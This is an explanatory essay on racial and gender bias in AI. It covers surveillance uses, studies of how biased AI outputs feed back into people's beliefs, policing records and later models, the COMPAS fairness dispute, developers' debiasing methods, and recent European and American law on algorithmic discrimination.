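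The Chinese government says its policies in Xinjiang prevent terrorism. The evidence about surveillance there is several years old, and much of the system relied on fairly simple rules and on officials typing in information, so the repression did not require advanced AI. But automation made it possible to watch millions of people whom the police could never have followed individually.

The case also shows that making face recognition more accurate does not always solve the problem. Better software would help a Black man whom American police arrest because of a false match, but a Uyghur in Sanmenxia would be worse off if the software recognised Uyghurs more reliably. These different dangers partly explain why some campaigners want face recognition to work equally well for every race while others want to ban it.

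States can direct the same tools at women. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described how Iran enforces its law requiring women to wear the hijab, or headscarf, in public. Approved users of an app called Nazer can report the number plate and location of a car in which a woman has her head uncovered. The app then alerts the police and triggers a text message warning the owner that the car may be seized. The discrimination comes from the law, but the app lets the state punish women whom no police officer has seen.

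## How biased output feeds back into people and new models

The fourth premise of the argument is that the harms described so far persist, because AI's outputs change the society from which later systems learn. People who see biased outputs may become more biased. Decisions made with AI may change the records, such as arrest records, that developers use to build the next system. Text written by AI may also end up in the training data of later models.

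A feedback loop amplifies a bias only if more of it comes back after each cycle than went in. If one point of bias returns as 1.2 points, the bias will grow every cycle, but if it returns as 0.8 points, it will fade unless something keeps adding to it.

### How people pick up a bias from AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these responses answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

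Fifty new people then did the task and saw the program's answer after giving their own. Before working with the program, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 56.3 per cent on average while they worked with it, and to 61.4 per cent by the last round. They weren't just copying, because they gave these answers before seeing the program's answers for the same faces.

The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose the faces gave no clue, and 53 per cent of the training answers were "more sad". A program that answered "more sad" at random 53 per cent of the time would match about half of those answers (0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50), while one that always answered "more sad" would match 53 per cent. Training for accuracy therefore favours the more extreme program. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers with this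 slight tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. When they used correct answers with the same tilt, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points. Language models can exaggerate in a similar way. A chatbot that always chose the most likely word would call every nurse "she", even if its training text did so only nine times in ten.

When people took the AI's place in the chain, the bias did not grow, and the next group did not pick it up. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. Much of this difference came from how the answers were labelled. Participants changed their answer 17 per cent of the time when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, and 32 per cent of the time when they presented a person's answers as the AI's.

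In another experiment, closer to the concern about white men, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. In the United States, only 44 per cent of financial managers are men of any race. Participants saw six faces at a time, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

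This is good evidence that biased pictures can strengthen a stereotype within minutes. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted until the next day. Participants were also guessing who probably held a job rather than deciding who should get it. The researchers never retrained the AI on the new, more biased answers, so they observed most of the feedback loop but not its last step.

The same process can improve people's judgement. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate program cut participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An AI that is less biased than its users might therefore make them less biased. Participants tended to notice the accurate program's influence more than the biased one's, although both programs influenced them about equally.

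### Following a biased hiring assistant

Biased AI advice can also affect decisions without changing what anyone believes, if people simply follow it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study of 528 people and 1,526 hiring decisions. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any decision that selected him.

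Because participants had to choose three of the four good candidates, their choices always favoured one group. Without advice, they chose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the non-white candidates. The researchers also copied the milder bias of three real language models, which recommended white candidates for these jobs about 74 per cent of the time. Participants then chose mostly white candidates 75 per cent of the time.

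Even people who thought the AI's advice was poor often followed it. When it recommended only non-white candidates for a well-paid job, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than when they had no advice.

However, participants had little to lose by following the AI's advice, because the candidates were equally good. Time was also short, so the recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. Real recruiters might resist more if a biased program recommended someone who was obviously worse. Wilson and colleagues also had participants make their unaided decisions first, so the study couldn't show whether people kept the AI's preferences once the advice stopped.

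Participants followed the AI whichever group it favoured. A program without a racial bias would therefore not pass one on to its users, and a program that favoured Black applicants would lead its users to do the same.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Chatbots could also change people's opinions by arguing with them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across nearly 19,000 conversations. They traced its advantage to how quickly it could produce large amounts of information.

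People may also resist an AI's opinions less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more open to its view. Many people assumed that an AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

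These experiments start with a persuasive conversation, which may be rare in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

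Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. A more sensitive scale that combined three questions showed a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert version failed partly because it raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the message. Rarity wasn't the only reason, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, yet their opinions moved no further than other users'. Users of the covert version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects in persuasion studies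 had not appeared in the real world.

This seriously weakens the idea that chatbots will gradually talk the public into old prejudices, but it matters less for the idea that stereotypes spread through everyday outputs. A chatbot can argue about basic income only when the topic comes up, but it can make a woman seem less experienced every time it drafts her résumé. Basic income is also an unfamiliar policy, while people encounter stereotypes about race and gender from childhood. A similar field experiment on those stereotypes would be much more informative than another short laboratory test.

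Some evidence suggests that the effects of a directed conversation can last for weeks, though they seem to fade. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented an unusually positive view of it to some of them. Those participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

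### Patrols and arrest records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to help police decide where to send officers. Police discover some crimes only because officers are there, so sending more officers to a neighbourhood adds to its crime record even if crime hasn't risen.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this mathematically in a simple way. A town has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, but crimes in the other neighbourhood go unrecorded and add no ball.

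If the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, A will on average keep getting 60 per cent of the patrols. The loop doesn't worsen the original imbalance on average, but no amount of further data corrects it.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next new ball is black is

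0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B).

When half the balls in the urn are black, 52.4 per cent of the new balls are black, which is also B's fair share of the patrols. When 60 per cent are black, 62.3 per cent of the new ones are. The black share is always higher among the new balls than among the existing ones, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol.

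With such similar crime rates, patrols would shift to B very slowly. If the urn starts with many balls, half of each colour, B's record would have to grow to about 30 billion times its original size before B got 90 per cent of the patrols. The shift is much faster when crime rates differ more and when the software discards old records, as some real programs do.

Ensign and colleagues simulated that faster version with data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had compiled for Oakland, California. One neighbourhood had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, though public health surveys suggested that drug crime was much more evenly spread, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. A fair division would send 61 per cent of patrols to the first neighbourhood, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Gebru notes that the hotspots predicted in Lum and Isaac's work were predominantly Black.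 The software can produce this result without information about race if police previously concentrated on Black neighbourhoods.

Reports from the public weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime even where no officer is present. In Oakland's two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, a fair division of patrols would be 57 to 43. If reports and police discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60 to 40 instead of 100 to 0. But residents report some types of crime more than others, and reporting also varies between areas. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program, its predictions remained unreliable even with many public reports.

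They also found a fix that doesn't require changing the software. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, police discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. Two neighbourhoods with equal crime then contribute equally to the record. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct division.

Employers have the same problem, since they learn how well people perform only if they hire them. The hiring algorithm that was rewarded for choosing unfamiliar kinds of applicants collects the missing evidence. That may be better than discarding data, although the employer has to take a chance on some applicants.

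The Oakland results come from simulations of what could happen if police followed such software. They show that the mechanism works but can't measure how strongly it has affected arrests in any real city.

### Models trained on generated text

AI-written text is spreading online, and developers also generate text to train new models. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested how training on such text affects gender bias. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model complete biographies from their real openings, trained it on the results, and repeated the process for five rounds.

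After each round, the researchers showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They compared how often it recognised men and women in the same profession. If it recognised 90 per cent of female nurses but 70 per cent of male nurses, for example, the gap for nursing would be 20 points. A combined score for all professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. The model became relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors, so it was strengthening existing stereotypes.

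Companies could miss this because the model kept getting better at predicting its training text, which is a common measure of quality. In the first round, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 42.1 to 42.0 per cent, while the gender gap had already risen to 15.8.

In the other versions of the experiment, generated text made the model more biased, but repeating the process did not keep adding to the bias. In one, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gap rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. This wasn't much of a recovery, because by then the model scored 24.6 per cent on a knowledge test with four options per question, about what guessing would produce. In another version, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model in each round. The gap jumped to 17.5 after one round and was 17.9 after five.

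Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* that bias could rise or fall. They gave another small model prompts about jobs, had it write new ones, and fed those back to it for three rounds. They measured bias partly as the share of prompts whose overall meaning was much closer to typically male prompts than to typically female ones, or the reverse. On this measure, a low starting bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109, while a high one fell from 0.273 to 0.203. They concluded that output drifts towards the model's own level of bias. If so, a fairly unbiased model would gradually make biased material less biased.

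That conclusion is tentative. After three rounds, the high-bias output was still far from the proposed resting level of 0.11 to 0.13. A simpler measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose for the low and medium starting levels and barely changed for the high one. Kattamuri and colleagues also never retrained the model, so they tested only the repeated-writing part of this loop.

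Large companies' models may behave differently from these two small ones. Proskurina and colleagues cite research in which keeping enough human text in the training data prevented or reduced a general decline in quality, though that doesn't guarantee it would do the same for bias. Successive commercial models have become less likely to favour white men in simple hiring tests, so if generated text has pushed them towards favouring white men, something else has outweighed its effect in those tests.

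### The lock-in theorem

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) give the most ambitious account of feedback in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They define "lock-in" as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief in a population and prove that, under certain conditions, a feedback loop between people and an AI will cause it.

In their model, a group of N agents, made up of one AI and N − 1 users, tries to estimate an unknown number. Each user regularly gets new evidence, which is correct on average but noisy. The AI combines the users' beliefs and tells them the result, and each user combines that with their own evidence. A table called the trust matrix records how much weight each agent gives to every other. For an AI with two users, it looks like this:

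| Whose belief is changing | Weight on the AI | Weight on user 1 | Weight on user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 0 means ignoring a belief, and a weight of 1 means accepting its stated confidence in full. Suppose a user's own evidence points to 10, with a confidence of 4. The AI reports 20, with a confidence of 6, and the user gives its belief a weight λ₂ of 0.5. The user then counts the AI's confidence as 3 and arrives at (4 × 10 + 3 × 20) / 7, or about 14.3, with a new confidence of 7.

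The mistake is that users treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs. If every user becomes one unit more confident, the AI's confidence rises by (N − 1)λ₁. Each user then adds λ₂ times that amount. One unit of confidence therefore comes back as

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units, without anybody having learned anything. If this number is above 1, confidence multiplies with each trip. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't keep up, so errors from the first few rounds permanently affect the answer. If the number is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth.

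Qiu and colleagues use an example with 101 agents to show how little trust is needed. With both trust values at 0.1, the result is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. The group still reaches the truth, but becomes overconfident on the way. With both values at 0.11, the result is 1.21, and one unit of confidence grows to about 45 units after 20 trips. With both at 0.09, the result is 0.81. Confidence then adds up to only about five times the original amount, and new evidence can still correct the group.

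If the weight the AI gives each user stays the same as the number of users grows, more users make lock-in easier, and a million of them would need trust values of only about 0.001. If the AI averages users' beliefs instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so a large number of users isn't enough for lock-in.

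The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final belief is. It proves only that the group will not settle on exactly the right number, so a group that settled on 10.1 when the truth was 10 would count as locked in.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language, using 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert that summarised everyone's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group converged towards one end of the scale. The simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the expert and received no new evidence. Unlike real people, they could not argue with friends, read a newspaper or stop asking the expert.

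### From a locked-in belief to a sexist one

Qiu and colleagues say they left out forces that work against lock-in, such as people checking facts and AI gaining abilities from sources other than its users. These could matter a great deal. A chatbot that looks up employment statistics can correct its users' beliefs about who works as a financial manager, if it gives the statistics more weight than their opinions. Users may also trust a chatbot less when they notice a bias, as some users of the covertly persuasive chatbot seem to have done.

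The mathematics applies most clearly to factual claims, such as "women in this industry are younger than men", because it assumes that there is a true number and that everyone's evidence points towards it on average. No measurement would settle a value judgement such as "men should be in charge". People could still converge on that view by repeating it to each other, but the theorem doesn't show when they would, or what evidence could change their minds.

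The early errors in the model are random, so the group is as likely to overestimate women's ability as men's. The model predicts a racist or sexist result only if people or the AI are assumed to start with a shared prejudice. That assumption is plausible for some beliefs, given what training data contains, but it needs its own evidence. Even without a feedback loop, people who all had the same misleading evidence could agree on a false belief.

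### Looking for the loop in real ChatGPT use

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If people were absorbing the model's ideas and new versions were learning from people, variety should fall, and fall faster after an update.

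Variety in these messages fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three updates the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

A change that occurs when a chatbot is updated is better evidence than a gradual trend, because most other influences change slowly. But an update can change what people use the chatbot for, even if the new version has learned nothing from its users. People who write about fewer subjects also do not necessarily hold fewer opinions, and the researchers did not measure whether users became more prejudiced.

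Of the studies described here, only the one by Qiu and colleagues looked for a complete loop in ordinary use, and they call their evidence early-stage. Velez and colleagues observed one part of a loop outside the laboratory, the effect of a chatbot on its users, and found that it was very small. The evidence for the policing loop and for bias from generated text comes from simulations and small models.

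AI companies could run a much better test by randomly giving some users a model trained on recent conversations and others a model trained without them, then comparing the two groups' judgements about race and gender several months later.

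## What technical fixes and law can correct

The argument's fifth premise is that the people who could correct a biased system gain from leaving it alone. Developers can retrain or edit a model, and regulators, courts and legislatures can force them to, so the premise needs checking for each of these groups. But first someone has to decide what a corrected system would look like, and reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

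### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police charged them with a new crime within two years. Among those not charged, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants.

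Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same thing for both groups. Its figures, like those of its critics, were correct. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants later faced new charges.

Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this can happen in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Her result uses four quantities:

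- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The true-positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend whom it flags anyway.

Suppose a program's precision and true-positive rate are both 70 per cent for each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffend, and a fifth of group B do.

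| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged (so that 70% reoffend) | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged by mistake | 150 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

An innocent person in group A is therefore four times as likely to be on the list, although the program is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each. The general formula is

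false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p).

Engineers cannot give a program the same precision, true-positive rate and false-positive rate for two groups unless the groups' base rates match or the program never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar limit for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

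A court could decide that false positives matter most, but cutting group A's false-positive rate to 7.5 per cent while keeping precision at 70 per cent would mean catching only 17.5 per cent of its reoffenders. If reoffenders' victims mostly live in the same neighbourhoods as they do, the missed reoffenders would harm group A too.

The base rates also come from police records, so Northpointe's figures may partly measure where officers patrol.

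A company can call its product fair by one measure even if it is unfair by another, and the company usually chooses the measure. For a program that helps decide who stays in jail, there is a good case for giving false positives more weight than Northpointe did, because the person wrongly flagged loses their freedom.

### What developers can change

Curating the training data is the most direct fix. In a 2021 paper on a process called PALMS, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on 80 short texts that answered sensitive questions in a way they considered appropriate. Human raters found that the model's answers then matched the intended values better. The method needs little data, but OpenAI's staff chose the values. Deleting text is riskier, since the filters described earlier removed African American Language much more often than other text. Better text also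 can't fix a program that predicts the wrong thing, such as medical costs instead of illness.

Counterfactual training adds altered copies of the training examples. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tested programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a physician and a secretary, the programs did better when "he" was the physician than when "she" was. The average difference was 21.1 points on a 100-point scale. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text and using less biased word embeddings removed the gap on their test, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

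Swapping demographic details works best when the swap is easy to define. A program can replace "he" with "she", but it can't as easily work out what career the same applicant would have had as a woman. Dialect is also hard. When Kondapally and colleagues tried to equalise scores for two dialects, they narrowed some gaps and widened others.

Developers can also edit the numbers inside a model. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction in word embeddings that separated "he" from "she" and removed it from words such as "nurse". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, 2019) found that much of the bias remained. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embeddings and had software sort the edited versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the original male and female bias 92.5 per cent of the time, because words such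 as "nurse" were still close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female words. Leftover information does no harm if a decision ignores it, and a similar edit by Karvonen and Marks nearly equalised hiring decisions, though it does not change differences in applicants' actual experience.

Pluralistic training addresses whose preferences a model learns. If 70 per cent of raters prefer one answer, ordinary post-training can teach the model to give it every time, so the other 30 per cent never get the answer they prefer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) suggests that a model could instead present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular group's perspective on request, or vary its answers in proportion to public opinion.

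Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The model they trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and was about as capable. That is encouraging, but the company still decided whom to ask and whether to use the result. Matching public opinion could also reproduce a prejudice that most of the public holds.

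These methods can fix a lot when a developer wants to use them. Laws matter most when the developer doesn't.

### Europe has postponed its main duties

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most demanding rules on paper. It classes AI as high-risk in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination, document how the systems work and ensure that people can oversee them.

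These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. Systems inside products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. An applicant whom a hiring program rejects today can still rely on older European equality law, which covers indirect discrimination, a concept similar to disparate impact. But the developer doesn't yet have to produce the records that would help prove such discrimination.

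European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, which makes racial bias hard to measure. The amendment should make bias easier to correct. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### New York's audits and the companies that skip them

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 21 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7.

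American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. That rule would have flagged the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, where the ratio was 0.67 (6.45 / 9.65), but not the average discrimination that Kline and colleagues found in 2022, where the ratio was 0.92 (23.0 / 25.1) even though the applicants otherwise differed only at random. A tool can therefore discriminate without its audit showing a warning sign. The city's law also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a bad ratio.

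*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report or notice doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an audit, published by New York State's comptroller in December 2025, of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department. Enforcement could improve, because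 the department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### Colorado's law became narrower before it took effect

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI, but it never took effect. The law gave developers and the companies using their products a duty of care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, which LawFuel described as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department's lawyers argued that the law would unconstitutionally force companies to prevent unintended differences between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. A judge froze enforcement three days after the department's motion, and on 14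 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without the duty of care.

Colorado's new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The law covers AI that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. After rejecting an applicant, a company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the AI played. It must also tell applicants how to request the product's name, the developer's name and the kinds of data the product used.

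Workday argues that most of the people who joined the age discrimination claim against it can't show that its AI ever scored them. Under Colorado's law, applicants would find out whether AI had scored them, which could help them answer that argument. Companies also can't use contracts to shift their liability for discrimination to each other, so both the vendor and the employer have a reason to test the software.

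An individual notice, however, doesn't reveal how other people fared, so an applicant still couldn't see a pattern of bias. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applicants can have a wrong employment date corrected, but not a prediction or a score. They can ask for a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these new rights, and until 2030 most offenders will first get 60 days to fix a violation. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

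### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact entered American law through *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect in 1965, it began requiring new workers in the better departments to pass two aptitude tests. The tests had little to do with the jobs, and Black applicants failed them more often. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employer could not use such a requirement unless it related to the work, whatever the employer had intended. Congress wrote the principle into the Act in 1991.

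The disparate impact doctrine is especially important for AI because a program can harm one group more than another without anyone intending it. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising enforcing the doctrine. According to the order (Federal Register, 2025), liability for unequal outcomes "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race". In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, told its investigators to close every pending charge based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

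The retreat continued in 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's hiring guidelines, the source of the 0.8 rule of thumb, were unconstitutional. According to the department's summary of the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A rejected applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the unequal outcome and name an equally effective alternative that would reduce it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is now close to withdrawing the guidelines. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has dropped disparate impact from its lending rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

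None of this repeals the employment statute. The June opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The Workday case continues on that basis. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026).

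The loss is greater in programmes that receive federal money, such as schools. According to HR Dive, the Supreme Court has held that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under the law covering these programmes, so they depend on the government to act. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the department stopped treating unintentional discrimination as a violation. Suppose a school district buys software that wrongly passes over Black pupils for advanced classes because it relies on a bad proxy for ability. The pupils' families can't bring a disparate-impact claim under that law, and the department won't bring one for them. They would have to rely on state law or show that someone discriminated deliberately.

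### The rules on "woke AI"

The federal government has also begun to use its purchasing power to shape how models behave. Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". A memo from the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add these requirements to their contract policies and to let staff report answers that break them. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its contract clause around the start of October (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues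 guidance on AI procurements*).

The order lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults it aims to prevent, so a model that treats Black and white applicants alike should comply. But it also lists concepts such as intersectionality and unconscious bias as examples of ideology. A vendor might therefore reasonably worry about advertising a test for bias against Black women, even though An and colleagues' results show that testing for race alone can miss a real difference. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked the government to remove the requirements, arguing that they are ill-defined.

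"Truth" also doesn't settle every case. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor, any race or gender would be accurate, so somebody has to decide how often each appears. A vendor that wants federal contracts now has a financial reason to care how the government would decide. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it, so a later administration could easily push vendors in another direction.

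### Could AI escape the law altogether?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) thinks that any kind of law will be hard to apply to autonomous AI agents. Courts hold people and companies responsible by asking what they intended and threatening them with punishment. An autonomous AI agent is not a legal person and is not deterred by prison, so Veitch argues that its actions are neither legal nor illegal.

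Courts can hold the owner of an AI system responsible even though the system isn't a legal person, just as they hold the owner of a lorry responsible for its faulty brakes. The judge in the Workday case accepted that a software vendor could be liable as an employer's agent, and under Colorado's new law, using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim. Veitch is more convincing on practical problems, drawing on the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz. Large companies can move between countries, while small, poorly funded agencies try to enforce the law in each one. Governments that buy surveillance software may also prefer to keep its faults secret. New York's misrouted calls and Colorado's part-time enforcer suggest that a lack of money and attention is a bigger obstacle than legal theory.

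### The case that developers have overcorrected

These legal fights reflect a disagreement about which way AI is now biased. The best-known example of overcorrection came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the feature and said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

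The hiring audits that found models favouring Black applicants and women provide more serious evidence. American law gives white men rejected by such models the same protection as anyone else. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of majority groups don't need stronger evidence than other plaintiffs to prove discrimination.

Overcorrection also has a plausible cause. If critics and courts punish a company only when its product disadvantages minorities, its safest course is to favor them. New Haven, Connecticut, did something like this when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done best. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. The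 Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cited his remark on the day of the June opinion.

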